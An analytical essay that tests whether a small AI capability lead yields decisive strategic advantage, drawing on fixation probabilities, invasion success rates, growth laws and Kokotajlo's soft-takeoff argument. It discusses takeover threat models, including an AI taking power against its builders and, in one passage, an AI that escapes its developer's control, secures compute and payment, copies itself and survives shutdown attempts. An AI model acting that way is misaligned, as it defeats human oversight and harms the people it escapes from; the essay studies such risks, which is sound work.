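# Does a small capability edge lead to decisive dominance? The AI takeover argument tested against invasion biology

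## The claim and the biology that can test it

In the study of artificial intelligence, a decisive strategic advantage is superiority great enough for one actor to achieve complete world domination. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, and pimpale writes in *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* that a lot of AI policy work now assumes the idea in the background. Some writers make the stronger claim that even a modest lead in AI would be enough, because the leader would pull away from everyone else and end up controlling everything.

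Ecologists and population geneticists have studied a similar question for about a century. If a new species reaches an island, or a new gene variant appears in a population, and it has some advantage over what is already there, does it take over? Sometimes it does, but often it dies out or coexists with the residents. Dan Hendrycks and co-authors have already likened AIs to invasive species. The comparison has limits, since species do not plan, sign treaties or steal each other's designs. But biologists have a good idea of what conditions must hold for a small advantage to lead to dominance, and we can check whether AI developers meet them.

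### The inference, step by step

The argument from a small lead to total control goes roughly like this:

1. An actor gets slightly ahead in AI.
2. The edge lasts, or it grows.
3. Rivals cannot resist, whether by catching up, banding together or hitting back.
4. That one actor controls the outcome.

Writers name different actors. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, argued that if China could not get millions of advanced chips, only the United States and its allies would have the most powerful models. They might then turn a temporary lead into a durable one, because AI systems can eventually help to make smarter AI systems. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, worries in *The AI Balance of Power* that the leading laboratories themselves might use superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) to launch cyberattacks or build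 new weapons and seize power. Bostrom also describes an AI system that takes over for itself, against the wishes of the project that built it.

Sullivan and Feldman, in *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), think that "even a narrow lead could prove decisive" if AI progress reaches superintelligence. They don't assume that it will, and they treat the ease of catching up as a separate question. That seems right, because someone can accept that superintelligence would be enormously powerful and still doubt that only one actor would have it.

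The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* entry notes that domination may require much more than the power to destroy, since the winner might have to be safe from every existing and future attack. Whether an advantage is decisive also depends on the opposition, so a technology that would have been enough to conquer the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. pimpale proposes a test that an observer could apply: an actor has the advantage if it can stop everyone else from developing stronger technology than its own while it carries on developing, and if it might plausibly be willing to do so.

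A unipolar outcome is a future shaped by one dominant actor. In a multipolar outcome there are several, and none can remove the others. Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, called the extreme unipolar case a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top. That agency could be a democratic world republic, a dictatorship or a machine. Amodei uses "unipolar" more loosely, for a world in which only one side has the best models. The label also depends on whether one counts states or companies. If only American companies had superintelligence, there would be one dominant state but possibly several dominant companies. Similarly, a species can take over an island without any single genetic line dominating the species.

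### Why Bostrom thinks a frontrunner could get there

Bostrom's argument is mostly about the speed of "takeoff", the climb from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. If takeoff lasts hours, days or weeks, the first project to start will almost certainly finish before any other begins. If it lasts years or decades, several projects will probably go through it at the same time. At speeds in between, either outcome is possible.

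So the size of a typical head start matters. To estimate it, Bostrom looked at six technologies that the United States and the Soviet Union competed to develop. The gap between the leader and the runner-up was about 49 months for the fission bomb, 36 for the fusion bomb, 4 for launching a satellite, 1 for launching a human, 4 for the intercontinental ballistic missile and 60 for missiles carrying several independently targeted warheads. These gaps are longer than a fast takeoff and shorter than a slow one. *How 2026 Could Decide the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, estimates that American AI firms lead Chinese ones by seven months, which is in the same range. Bostrom's sample is small, though, and all six cases involve the same two superpowers.

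A lead of months might still be decisive if progress speeds up along the way. In Bostrom's example, takeoff lasts a year and one project starts six months before the next. The leading project's AI takes nine months to reach the "crossover" point, where it contributes more to its own improvement than everyone outside it does. It then drives its own progress and reaches strong superintelligence three months later. The leader therefore finishes at month 12, three months before the follower reaches crossover. Bostrom compares this to two cyclists on a steep hill, whose separation grows once the one in front starts down the other side.

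The acceleration does nearly all the work here. At a steady pace the follower would be halfway up when the leader finished, which is a big gap but a much less frightening one. (Daniel Kokotajlo has argued, in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, that a gradual takeoff could produce a single winner as well.)

Followers can also copy the leader. Bostrom accepts that this works against the leader, but doubts that the effect keeps growing as the gap widens. A laggard with outdated technology may be unable to use the leader's discoveries, and a leader far enough ahead might stop its discoveries from leaking or sabotage its competitors. An AI system would also avoid some of the problems that slow down large human organisations, because its parts need not have interests of their own and it would have no disgruntled employees for a rival to poach.

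Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, made what is probably the most important objection in a guest passage in *Superintelligence 7* (KatjaGrace 2014), a reading-group post on Bostrom's chapter. He argued that new technologies usually spread. A small group with a better technology still does research more slowly than the rest of the world combined, unless the technology is good enough to offset the difference in size, and the group will usually do better by selling its invention than by keeping it to itself. Christiano reckoned that a team with a budget of a billion dollars would need something like a 10,000-fold jump in productivity to outcompete everyone else. The objection gets weaker as projects get bigger, since by the same arithmetic a project with a hundred billion dollars would need a 100-fold jump, which is still large.

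The leader also might not use its advantage. Bostrom thinks the United States may have had a decisive military advantage from 1945 to 1949, when it was the only nuclear power, but it did not conquer the world. He expects cost, moral objections, risk aversion and the difficulty of holding a conspiracy together to restrain a unified AI system less than they restrain human groups. He may be right, but that depends on the AI's goals, which a lead in capability does not determine.

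### What can happen to an invader

Biologists call the newcomer the invader and the population it meets the resident. Even a single mutant gene counts as an invader, so the term doesn't imply aggression. An invader starts out rare and must first become established, meaning that it sustains itself and chance is no longer likely to wipe it out. *Naturalization and invasion of alien plants* (Richardson, Pyšek and colleagues, 2000) draws this line for plants. "Casual" plants may flower and even reproduce occasionally, but they disappear unless people keep reintroducing them, while "naturalized" plants, the established ones, sustain their populations over many life cycles without help.

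After that, three things can happen in the long run:

- The invader fails. In the Monteverde cloud forest of Costa Rica, the ornamental shrub *Brugmansia candida* persists for a while after cultivation, but only temporarily.
- It coexists with the residents. *Impatiens walleriana*, the garden plant known as busy lizzie, has fully naturalized and spread at Monteverde, where it is one alien plant in a forest full of native ones.
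- It replaces them. Grey squirrels from North America have replaced the native red squirrel across most of England and Wales, partly by competing for food and partly by carrying a virus that kills reds.

Ecologists call it competitive exclusion when one species disappears because another uses the shared resources better. The matching term within a species is fixation, which means that a gene variant reaches 100 percent of the population. Exclusion and fixation correspond to a unipolar outcome, and coexistence corresponds to a multipolar one.

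Richardson and colleagues use "invasive" only for naturalized plants that spread, with a rough threshold of more than 100 metres in under 50 years for plants that travel by seed. They estimate that about 10 percent of invasive plants change the character of ecosystems over substantial areas. So a plant can succeed at every stage and spread across a country without dominating any ecosystem. Success can also be temporary. The standard framework for describing invasions, which *Evolutionary dynamics of tree invasions* summarises, includes populations that boom and then collapse.

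Geneticists measure an advantage with the selection coefficient, *s*, the proportional reproductive advantage of one type over another per generation. If each resident leaves one descendant on average and each invader leaves 1 + *s*, the ratio of invaders to residents grows by a factor of 1 + *s* every generation. Writing *p* for the invader's share of the population, after *t* generations:

*p*ₜ / (1 − *p*ₜ) = (1 + *s*)ᵗ × *p*₀ / (1 − *p*₀)

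An invader grows from 1 percent of the population to 99 percent in about 924 generations if it has a 1 percent advantage (*s* = 0.01), and in about 96 generations if it has a 10 percent advantage.

This is the best version of the case that a small edge leads to total dominance. As long as *s* is positive and constant, its size affects only how quickly the invader takes over. But the equation makes strong assumptions: numbers are large enough that luck doesn't matter, the advantage stays the same however common the invader becomes, both types compete for exactly the same things, and the residents never improve. If any of these is false, the invader may stall or vanish.

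### Capability is not fitness

A benchmark score, an AI model's result on a standard test, is a trait, like running speed in an antelope. Fitness is the growth in share that the trait brings. Speed raises an antelope's fitness a lot where predators cause most deaths, but hardly at all where drought does.

Bostrom similarly points out that if we learned a future AI would have an IQ of 6,455, we would have no idea what it could do. He therefore prefers to ask whether a system excels at strategically important tasks, such as hacking, persuasion or technology research. Even this doesn't measure fitness, because a system can excel at a task without gaining ground by it. As pimpale notes, a new weapon may require electrical power, physical experiments and slow integration into existing forces, and more intelligence doesn't necessarily supply any of these quickly.

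Economists make a similar distinction. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a modelling study from the research organisation RAND, separates the quality of a bloc's AI from its deployment, the extent to which the bloc turns AI into productive work. A bloc with the better model can lose ground to one that uses a slightly worse model everywhere.

It also matters who collects the gains. KatjaGrace imagines an AI program that has spread everywhere and whose copies together outperform all of humanity, but which has no strategic advantage because different people control different copies. For AI, then, one has to specify whose share is growing and of what, such as revenue, computing power, users or military strength. An actor can gain in one while losing in another.

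### An edge in size and an edge in growth rate

People use "ahead" for two different things, and only one of them corresponds to *s*.

Suppose company A has 120 units of computing power, company B has 100, and both double every year. After ten years A has 122,880 units and B has 102,400. A started out larger but grows no faster than B, so its share of the total stays at about 55 percent, even though the gap between them has grown from 20 units to 20,480.

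Now suppose B grows by a factor of 2.2 each year while A still doubles. Although B starts behind, it passes A in just under two years and holds 99 percent of the total after about fifty. In genetics terms, B has a selection coefficient of 0.1.

A lead in time, like the six months in Bostrom's example, is at first an edge in size. It becomes an edge in growth rate only if being ahead makes an actor improve faster than its rivals. Sytsma asks a similar question about competing economies, whether an early lead limits or reinforces itself, and finds that either can happen in the model, depending on how strong the feedbacks are. Much of the disagreement about decisive strategic advantage is probably about whether a lead reinforces itself, though people on both sides often argue about the size of the lead instead.

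Whether a small edge in AI leads to dominance therefore depends on five questions:

- Does the invader survive while it is rare? A better AI project can run out of money or luck before its advantage has had time to count.
- Does its lead widen, or does it merely persist?
- Do its rivals have separate niches, such as customers, resources or territory that the leader cannot easily take?
- Do they catch up, by copying or by improving on their own?
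- Can the leader attack them, and so remove rivals that it could not outcompete?

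## Why most invaders with an advantage still die out

In the growth equation, an invader that already makes up 1 percent of the population takes over steadily. But a new mutation starts as a single copy in one individual, and that individual may starve or be eaten before it breeds, however good its genes are. Most advantageous mutations vanish early for reasons like these.

According to *Fisher's historic 1922 paper On the dominance ratio* (Charlesworth, 2022), students are often surprised that a mutation with a 10 percent advantage has about an 80 percent chance of disappearing, even from a very large population. The geneticist Ronald Fisher set up the problem of calculating this chance in 1922, and J. B. S. Haldane found the simple answer in 1927.

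### Haldane's result

In a large population of constant size, each resident leaves one offspring on average, and a mutant with advantage *s* leaves an average of 1 + *s*. The actual number varies by luck. Fisher assumed that it follows a Poisson distribution, the usual formula for counting individually unlikely events, because each offspring has only a tiny chance of coming from any particular parent. *P* is the probability that the mutant's line never dies out.

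1. The mutant leaves exactly *j* offspring with probability exp(−(1 + *s*)) × (1 + *s*)ʲ / *j*!.
2. Its line dies out only if the lines of all its offspring do. Each offspring starts from the same position as its parent, so each line dies out with probability 1 − *P*, and all *j* of them do with probability (1 − *P*)ʲ.
3. Multiplying these together and adding up over every possible *j* gives 1 − *P* = exp(−(1 + *s*)*P*).
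4. Taking logarithms gives −ln(1 − *P*) = (1 + *s*)*P*. The left side equals *P* + *P*²/2 + *P*³/3 + …, so dividing by *P* and subtracting 1 leaves *s* = *P*/2 + *P*²/3 + ….
5. If *s* is small then *P* is small too, and the terms after the first hardly matter. So *P* ≈ 2*s*.

(*P* = 0 also solves the equation in step 3, but when *s* is positive the other solution is the right one.)

Solving the equation exactly gives these figures:

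| Advantage (*s*) | Chance that the line survives | Chance that it dies out |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 percent | 0.2 percent | 99.8 percent |
| 1 percent | 2 percent | 98 percent |
| 10 percent | 18 percent | 82 percent |
| 100 percent | 80 percent | 20 percent |

A new mutation that gives its carriers a 1 percent reproductive advantage still dies out about 98 times in 100, and even one that doubles their reproductive rate dies out one time in five.

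A small advantage barely changes a single individual's odds of leaving offspring. A mutant with no advantage has a 37 percent chance of leaving none, and a 10 percent advantage only lowers this to 33 percent. Selection favors the mutant reliably only once there are many copies, because chance differences between individuals then largely average out.

Luck can also make a mutation with no advantage look superior. Fisher calculated that such a mutation has only a 2 percent chance of lasting 100 generations, but that those that do last have about 50 copies on average by then. Someone who saw only the survivors might well mistake their fiftyfold growth for evidence of an advantage.

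A resident population can still lose to better competitors if the same kind of mutation keeps appearing. If each appearance has a 2 percent chance of taking hold, then after about 35 appearances it is more likely than not that at least one has done so. Chance determines which one. Charlesworth points out that populations under the same selection pressure may therefore adapt through different genes, as human populations have done in becoming resistant to malaria.

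### Starting with more than one copy

Haldane's formula covers a single mutant. *On the Probability of Fixation of Mutant Genes in a Population* (Kimura, 1962) also covers an invader that starts with a larger share. It treats the share *p* as a continuous quantity that selection pushes up and chance moves up or down. In a population of *N* individuals that each carry two copies of every gene, selection raises *p* by an average of *sp*(1 − *p*) per generation, and the random change has a variance of *p*(1 − *p*)/(2*N*).

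Let *u*(*p*) be the probability that the invader eventually reaches fixation. The chance of eventual success today must equal its average over the positions the invader might occupy tomorrow. For small changes this condition becomes

½ × variance × *u*″ + push × *u*′ = 0

where the primes stand for rates of change with respect to *p*. Both the push and the variance contain *p*(1 − *p*), so it cancels and leaves *u*″ = −4*Ns* × *u*′. The slope of *u* therefore shrinks exponentially as *p* rises. Since *u* must be 0 when the invader is absent and 1 when it has taken over, the solution is

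*u*(*p*) = (1 − exp(−4*Nsp*)) / (1 − exp(−4*Ns*))

With *N* = 1,000 there are 2,000 gene copies in the population. If *s* = 0.01, the formula gives:

| Starting copies | Starting share | Chance of fixation | Chance with no advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 percent | 2 percent | 0.05 percent |
| 20 | 1 percent | 33 percent | 1 percent |
| 100 | 5 percent | 86 percent | 5 percent |
| 200 | 10 percent | 98 percent | 10 percent |

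Nearly all of the invader's risk of dying out comes while it is still rare. If it reaches a tenth of this population and keeps its 1 percent advantage, it will almost certainly replace the rest.

An invader's chance of taking over in the table depends on its number of copies, not its share of the population. A share *p* corresponds to 2*Np* copies, so 4*Nsp* equals 2*s* times the number of copies, and the population size drops out. In a population a thousand times larger, 100 copies would be only 0.005 percent of the total but would still have an 86 percent chance. An invader with a smaller advantage needs more copies. For a better-than-even chance, a 1 percent advantage requires about 35 copies and a 0.1 percent advantage about 350.

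An inferior type can also replace all others by chance if the population is small. With *N* = 50, a new mutation with a 1 percent *disadvantage* does so about 0.3 percent of the time, roughly a third as often as a neutral one. At *N* = 1,000 this practically never happens.

### What changes when the assumptions do

Both results assume that the advantage stays constant, that the population stays the same size and mates at random, and that the number of offspring varies only mildly, following a Poisson distribution. In 2008, Patwa and Wahl reviewed research that relaxes these assumptions. Uecker and Hermisson (2011), in *On the Fixation Process of a Beneficial Mutation in a Variable Environment*, cite that review for a large literature on complications such as divided populations, patchy habitats and interference between genes, some of which matter a lot.

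Luck plays a bigger part when a few individuals produce most of the young. Boenkost, González Casanova and colleagues (2020), in *Haldane's formula in Cannings models*, proved for a broad class of models that a mutation's chance of survival is about 2*s* divided by the variance in offspring number. The variance is about 1 in the Poisson case. If it were 10, a mutation with a 1 percent advantage would survive only about 0.2 percent of the time. Geneticists often express this effect as the effective population size, which is the size of an idealised population in which chance would be equally strong. This is the *N* to use in the exponents of Kimura's formula, and it can be much smaller than the actual number of individuals. The blog post *couple of notes on fixation prob. of beneficial allele* explains that Haldane's and Kimura's answers differ slightly even without this correction because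 Haldane's population is infinite, so a mutation has to avoid extinction forever, whereas in a finite population it is safe once every individual carries it.

A mutant with a small advantage *s* is more likely to survive in a growing population, because everyone leaves more offspring and fewer lines die out by accident. Otto and Whitlock (1997) showed in *The Probability of Fixation in Populations of Changing Size* that if the population grows by a fraction *r* each generation, the survival chance rises to about 2(*s* + *r*). An advantage of 0.1 percent would normally succeed about once in 500 attempts, but in a population growing at 1 percent per generation it succeeds about once in 46. This benefit gets smaller as the population approaches the limit of its resources. In a shrinking population, the survival chance falls, and if the decline is as fast as the advantage is large, the mutant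 has almost no chance.

A mutant's chance of survival also depends on how the population stops growing. Uecker and Hermisson compared populations that level off because fewer young are born with populations that level off because more individuals die. Total numbers follow the same curve in both, but a mutant is more likely to die out in the second, because births and deaths are both more frequent there and chance has a larger effect.

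Kimura also let the advantage vary at random from one generation to the next. This is probably the most important complication for an invader that is already numerous, because large numbers protect it against accidents that strike individuals separately but not against a bad year that hits them all at once. Suppose a type gains 50 percent on its competitors in good years and loses 40 percent in bad ones. Its average is a 5 percent gain, but a good year followed by a bad one leaves it with 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 of what it had. Kimura found that if the average advantage is less than half the variance, a gene can disappear from even an enormous population despite being better on average. In one of his examples, where the average advantage is a tenth of the variance, a gene that starts at 1 percent of the population reaches fixation only about 3 percent of the time.

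Splitting a population into local groups affects a favoured gene's chance of spreading to the whole population less than one might expect, as long as the groups persist. But if groups die out at random and migrants refill the empty places, a gene can spread through its entire group and still be lost when that group dies out. This can greatly reduce a weakly favoured gene's chance of taking over the whole population, according to *Probability of fixation of a favoured allele in a subdivided population*.

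Random mating matters most when an advantage shows only in individuals that inherit two copies of a gene. While the gene is rare, its carriers seldom mate with each other, so hardly any offspring inherit two copies and benefit. In Kimura's population of 1,000, such a gene with a 1 percent advantage has about a 0.25 percent chance of taking over, an eighth of the usual figure.

### From genes to whole species

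A mutant gene appears in a population already adapted to its environment, whereas an introduced species may find the winter too cold or have nothing to eat. Unlike a mutation, though, an introduced species often arrives in a group.

Propagule pressure is the number of individuals that people release, counting both the size of each release and the number of releases. *Dissecting the null model for biological invasions* (Cassey, Delean and colleagues, 2018) pooled 96 relationships between propagule pressure and establishment from 56 studies of plants, invertebrates and vertebrates. The mean effect size was 0.47 on a transformed scale (95 percent credible interval 0.34 to 0.59), which converts to a correlation of about 0.44. That is strong for ecology, but it leaves most of the variation in establishment success unexplained.

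Experiments show more clearly how the chance of establishment changes with the number of founders. Researchers started replicate populations with different numbers of founders and counted how many survived a set period. Combining 11 such studies, Cassey and colleagues found that ten times as many founders multiplied the odds of establishment by 11.1 (credible interval 7.0 to 18.5). Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so if 10 founders had a 20 percent chance, 100 founders would have about a 74 percent chance. Nearly all of the improvement came between 10 and 100 founders. Most populations that started below that range failed, and extra founders above it added little.

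The wider dataset calls for some caution. The effect was weaker in analyses that included other explanations alongside the number released. This could partly be a statistical artefact, since adding predictors tends to shrink the effect of each one, but propagule pressure may also be a proxy for other factors, such as how fast a species breeds. The effect was also weaker for plants than for animals, perhaps because many plants can reproduce without a partner. However, the pattern did not come mainly from the much-studied birds of New Zealand, despite critics' suspicions, and Cassey and colleagues found no sign of publication bias.

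Having more founders gives an invader more chances to get lucky, but small populations can also shrink because they are small, which biologists call an Allee effect. Scattered animals may fail to find mates, small flocks may fail to spot predators, and isolated plants may attract no pollinators. In North America, small outlying colonies of the spongy moth often die out because too few of the females find a male.

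A common way to write a strong Allee effect makes the growth rate per head equal to

*r*(1 − *n*/*K*)(*n*/*A* − 1)

where *n* is the number of individuals, *K* is the number the habitat can support and *A* is a threshold. With *r* = 0.1, *K* = 1,000 and *A* = 50, a population of 60 grows by about 1.9 percent per unit of time and a population of 40 shrinks by about 1.9 percent. At 10 individuals the decline is nearly 8 percent.

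Haldane's mutant is expected to increase at any population size, so it dies out only through bad luck. A population below its Allee threshold, however, is expected to die out, even if the species would do well once it was common. If the threshold is 50 and the habitat can support 1,000 individuals, a group of 20 will still disappear unless chance or another release raises its number above 50.

### How often introduced species succeed

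The best-known estimate is the "tens rule", which Mark Williamson and Alastair Fitter proposed in the 1990s. Under this rule, about one in ten imported species appears in the wild, about one in ten of those establishes itself, and about one in ten established species becomes a pest. At exactly one in ten, that implies one pest for every thousand imported species, but Williamson and Fitter used "one in ten" to mean anything between 5 and 20 percent.

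Vertebrates do far better than this. Jonathan Jeschke and David Strayer looked at freshwater fish, mammals and birds that people had moved between Europe and North America. About half of the introduced species established themselves, and about half of those went on to spread. That makes roughly one success in four over the two steps, where the tens rule would suggest one in a hundred. For plants, William Pfadenhauer and Bethany Bradley compared worldwide records of established and invasive species, and they too found that more than a tenth of the established ones become invasive. (Part of the disagreement is about words, since a count of spreading species will come out higher than a count of pests.)

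Gaps in the records distort all of these numbers, and not always in the same direction:

- **The tens rule.** Nobody writes down most of the seeds and insects that arrive by accident and die within a season. Leaving out failures makes establishment look easier than it is. An established species may also take decades to become a pest, and counting it too early makes the last step look harder.
- **The vertebrate figures.** People notice a new deer or duck and often keep notes when they release one, so these records are better than most. But a failed release of a few animals is still easier to miss than a success. People also tended to choose species that they expected to thrive, and they often released them repeatedly. The 50 percent is therefore the success rate of a favoured group, and a species counts as a success if just one of its releases took.
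- **The plant data.** These start from species that have already established, so they can't tell us how many failed earlier. Botanists may also overlook an inconspicuous plant that stays put, which pushes the invasive share up, while a country that has never surveyed its invasive plants pushes it down.

The chance that an invader succeeds could be well under 1 percent for a stray insect and over 50 percent for a mammal that people release repeatedly, so no single one of these figures applies to all invaders.

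Biological control is a useful test because people want the invader to succeed. Agencies look for an insect that attacks a pest, test it, breed it and release it, often by the hundreds or thousands, where prey is plentiful. BIOCAT, an international database of insects released against insect pests, lists more than 6,000 introductions up to 2010. Only about a third led to establishment, and about a tenth brought the pest under satisfactory control. Insects released against weeds have done better, establishing more often than not. These records are imperfect too. Nobody followed up some of the releases, which probably makes the success rate look too low, while agencies have more reason to publicise successes than failures. Still, many of these insects failed despite large numbers, abundant food and human help, so avoiding bad luck early on is not enough when a species is poorly matched to its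 new environment.

### Which AI actors face this barrier

A leading AI laboratory, unlike a lone mutant, already has a large share of the computing power, customers and skilled staff. If it also has a lasting advantage in growth, the chance extinction that eliminates most rare mutants gives its rivals almost no protection. They would need some other defence, such as separate niches or an advantage that weakens as the leader grows. Kimura's fluctuating selection could still bring a large laboratory down, since one bad year for funding or one failed bet on a new design affects the whole company. A new entrant does face the risk of early chance extinction, although its odds are better in a fast-growing market, as a mutant's are in a growing population. There may also be something like an Allee threshold if a model needs many users before it earns enough to pay for the next one.

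A single AI system that escaped its developer's control would start as a population of one. It would need somewhere to run and a way to pay for it, and an operator might shut it down before it had either. Software can copy itself quickly, though, so it might pass the range of 10 to 100 individuals much faster than an animal would. It's less clear how much safety the copies would bring, because Haldane's calculation treats each line's fate as independent, while identical copies share the same weaknesses and one security patch or detection method could remove them all. Even if each escape had only a 2 percent chance of lasting, there would be about a 50 percent chance that at least one of 35 independent escapes lasted, so a record of early failures would be weak evidence that the next one would fail too.

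## How growth laws decide whether a lead widens

Once an invader has enough copies that chance is unlikely to wipe it out, a constant advantage will make it dominant, and biologists can calculate how long this takes. But an advantage stays constant only under one kind of growth. Under other kinds, the weaker type persists indefinitely, or the leader wins even if it is no better than its rivals.

### The log-odds rule

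A constant advantage *s* multiplies the ratio of invaders to residents by 1 + *s* each generation. The logarithm of that ratio, called the log odds, therefore rises by ln(1 + *s*) per generation, or about *s* if *s* is small. On a graph of log odds against time, the takeover is a straight line with that slope.

To grow from a 10 percent share to a 90 percent share, an invader must raise its log odds from −2.2 (odds of 1 to 9) to +2.2 (odds of 9 to 1). This takes about 4.4/*s* generations, or about 440 generations for a 1 percent advantage and 4,400 for a 0.1 percent advantage.

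Takeovers can look more sudden than they are because hardly anyone notices the early growth. Going from 0.1 percent to 1 percent takes about 2.3/*s* generations, more than half the time it takes to go from 10 to 90 percent.

Scientists closely tracked several such takeovers by variants of SARS-CoV-2, the virus that causes Covid-19. The Alpha variant emerged in southeast England in September 2020 and made up about 95 percent of new infections in England by mid-February 2021. Davies and colleagues (2021), in *Estimated transmissibility and impact of SARS-CoV-2 lineage B.1.1.7 in England*, estimated that each Alpha case infected 43 to 90 percent more people than a case of the older variants. By the log-odds rule, an advantage of that size takes a variant from 10 to 90 percent of infections in roughly 7 to 12 rounds of infection, or five to ten weeks at about five and a half days per round.

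Delta, which began spreading in England in the spring of 2021, then replaced Alpha. Public Health England estimated that Delta was about 60 percent more transmissible than Alpha within households, and reported in June that it accounted for over 90 percent of new cases. Omicron, which South African scientists reported on 24 November 2021, spread faster still. *Rapid epidemic expansion of the SARS-CoV-2 Omicron variant in southern Africa* (Viana, Moyo and colleagues, 2022) estimated that Omicron's log odds against Delta rose by 0.24 per day in Gauteng province (95 percent interval 0.16 to 0.33). At that rate, Omicron's share against Delta would rise from 10 to 90 percent in about 18 days.

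This virus is close to an ideal case for replacement. All variants need people they can infect, and catching one usually gives some protection against the others, so their niches overlap almost completely. People also mix quickly, so a better variant soon meets its competitors everywhere. When reduced travel slowed this mixing, different variants led in different places. In early 2021, Alpha was dominant in Britain, Beta in South Africa and Gamma in Brazil. Even here, *s* wasn't constant, because much of Omicron's advantage came from infecting people who were immune to earlier variants and so depended on how many such people there were.

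AI companies that sell similar models to the same customers might resemble virus variants in this respect, at least if customers can switch easily. But the rule also requires the better company to keep growing faster by the same proportion every year, which depends on how growth changes with size.

### Three kinds of growth

The log-odds line is straight because each copy reproduces at the same rate however many copies there are. Chemists who study the origin of life have looked at molecules for which this is false. They use the word "replicator" for anything that makes copies of itself, and one formula covers the main cases:

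d*x*/d*t* = *k* × *x*ᵖ

Here *x* is the amount of the replicator, *k* is its basic copying speed, and the exponent *p* describes how total growth depends on the amount already there. (In earlier sections, *p* meant population share.) Dividing by *x* gives the growth rate per copy, *k* × *x*ᵖ⁻¹. As the replicator becomes more common, this rate falls if *p* is below 1, stays the same if *p* is exactly 1, and rises if *p* is above 1.

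All three cases have chemical or biological examples:

- ***p* below 1.** In 1986 Günter von Kiedrowski made a short piece of DNA that copied itself without enzymes, and its growth was roughly proportional to the square root of the amount present. A strand tends to stick to its own copy, and paired strands can't act as templates. The number of pairs is proportional to the square of the number of free strands, so when most strands are paired, the free ones increase only as the square root of the total. This gives *p* = 0.5.
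- ***p* equal to 1.** Bacteria with plenty of food grow this way, and so do the mutants in the log-odds rule.
- ***p* above 1.** Manfred Eigen and Peter Schuster described the "hypercycle" in the late 1970s, a ring of molecules in which each helps the next one to copy itself. Growth depends on meetings between molecules, and these increase with the square of their number, so *p* = 2. Animals that struggle to find mates when scarce are in a similar position, which is one source of the Allee effects described earlier.

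Eörs Szathmáry and Irina Gladkih showed in 1989 that when the types compete for limited space and *p* is below 1, they all persist, because any type that becomes rare grows very fast relative to its numbers and recovers. Szathmáry called this the "survival of everybody". This protection weakens if the molecules are so dilute that strands seldom pair up, since growth is then close to exponential. With *p* = 1, the type with the largest *k* wins, however rare it is at the start. With *p* above 1, the type with the largest *k* × *x*ᵖ⁻¹ at the start wins, so between types with equal *k*, the one that starts out more abundant wins.

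A small example shows how different these are. Two types have the same *k* and unlimited room, and one starts at 1.1 while the other starts at 1. The ratio between them changes as follows:

| | Start | *t* = 1/*k* | *t* = 1.8/*k* | *t* = 1.9/*k* | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *p* = 0.5 | 1.10 | 1.07 | 1.05 | 1.05 | Tends to 1 |
| *p* = 1 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.10 | Stays at 1.10 |
| *p* = 1.5 | 1.10 | 1.22 | 3.5 | about 209 | Grows without limit |

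In the last row, the leader's size goes to infinity just after *t* = 1.9/*k*, when its rival's size is only about 460. The rival's size would go to infinity at *t* = 2/*k*.

In all three rows, the follower is behind the leader by a time of about 0.1/*k*, and this delay never changes because both types move along the same curve. The growth law determines how large a size ratio that delay produces. A lead measured in months could therefore stay constant while the ratio of the two sizes rose from 1.1 to 200.

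Nothing real grows to infinity, and the ratio between leader and rival rises steeply only as the leader approaches it. In the *p* = 1.5 case, the rival would be at 7.6 if some limit stopped the leader at size 10, and at 164 if the limit were 1,000. So even when *p* is above 1, a small head start turns into dominance only if growth continues through several orders of magnitude before reaching a limit.

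If one type has a higher *k* and *p* is below 1, the ratio of their sizes settles at the ratio of their *k*s raised to the power 1/(1 − *p*). With a 10 percent higher *k*, the better type ends up only 1.21 times as large as its competitor at *p* = 0.5, or 55 percent of the total. The ratio is about 2.6 at *p* = 0.9 and nearly 14,000 at *p* = 0.99. When *p* is just below 1, the weaker type survives mathematically but might be too small to matter, so a persistent edge in *k* can produce something close to a unipolar outcome even if *p* doesn't exceed 1.

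With *p* above 1, a better type can still lose. At *p* = 1.5, a 5 percent higher *k* just makes up for the 10 percent head start in the example. A newcomer starting at a hundredth of the leader's size would need ten times the leader's *k*, or a hundred times at *p* = 2. Biologists call it a priority effect when the outcome depends on who arrived first rather than who is stronger. The growth law that would most favour today's leading AI company would also least favour a small upstart or an escaped system with a somewhat better design.

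### Kokotajlo's argument and its flaw

In the essay on soft takeoff that AI Impacts republished in 2019, Daniel Kokotajlo tried to show that a lead could become decisive even without a sudden jump. He took over Paul Christiano's picture of a future "like the Industrial Revolution but 10x-100x faster" and argued roughly as follows:

1. During the industrial era, a country 30 years ahead of everyone else could have conquered the world. Germany in 1939, for example, might have beaten the whole world of 1910.
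2. If progress is 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of between 3 years and 0.3 years should be worth as much as 30 years was then.
3. Leads of that length are fairly common in technology.
4. A leader can keep its own discoveries secret while using everyone else's published ones, so its lead should grow.

He put the chance that a single AI project could gain a decisive strategic advantage in such a world at 30 percent or more. The leader would not need to out-innovate the rest of the world combined, he argued, because it would have everyone's public ideas as well as its own secret ones. He also didn't expect spying to speed up as much as research. Soviet spies had penetrated the Manhattan Project, he pointed out, but the Soviet Union still took four more years to make a bomb.

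Commenters attacked the last step, but Kokotajlo thought they had missed the real error. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (2021), he wrote that he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. If a follower gains 10 ideas a year and the leader has 30 secret ones, the leader is three years ahead. If general progress speeds up so that the follower gains 100 ideas a year, the same 30 secrets give a lead of less than four months. The leader would then need 300 secret ideas to stay three years ahead.

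Kokotajlo compared the projects to two identical cars accelerating onto a highway. If one enters the ramp three seconds before the other, the distance between them grows, but the first car stays three seconds ahead. The same happens if every project relies on its own discoveries. But if 90 percent of the leader's new ideas come from public research, it is as though a strong wind were pushing both cars equally. The distance still grows slightly, while the lead in seconds shrinks dramatically.

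Public ideas add the same amount to every actor, whatever its size, as in the growth law with *p* = 0. A world of open research could therefore accelerate rapidly while the relative gaps between its members shrink. Dominance depends on how much of an actor's growth comes from its own stock.

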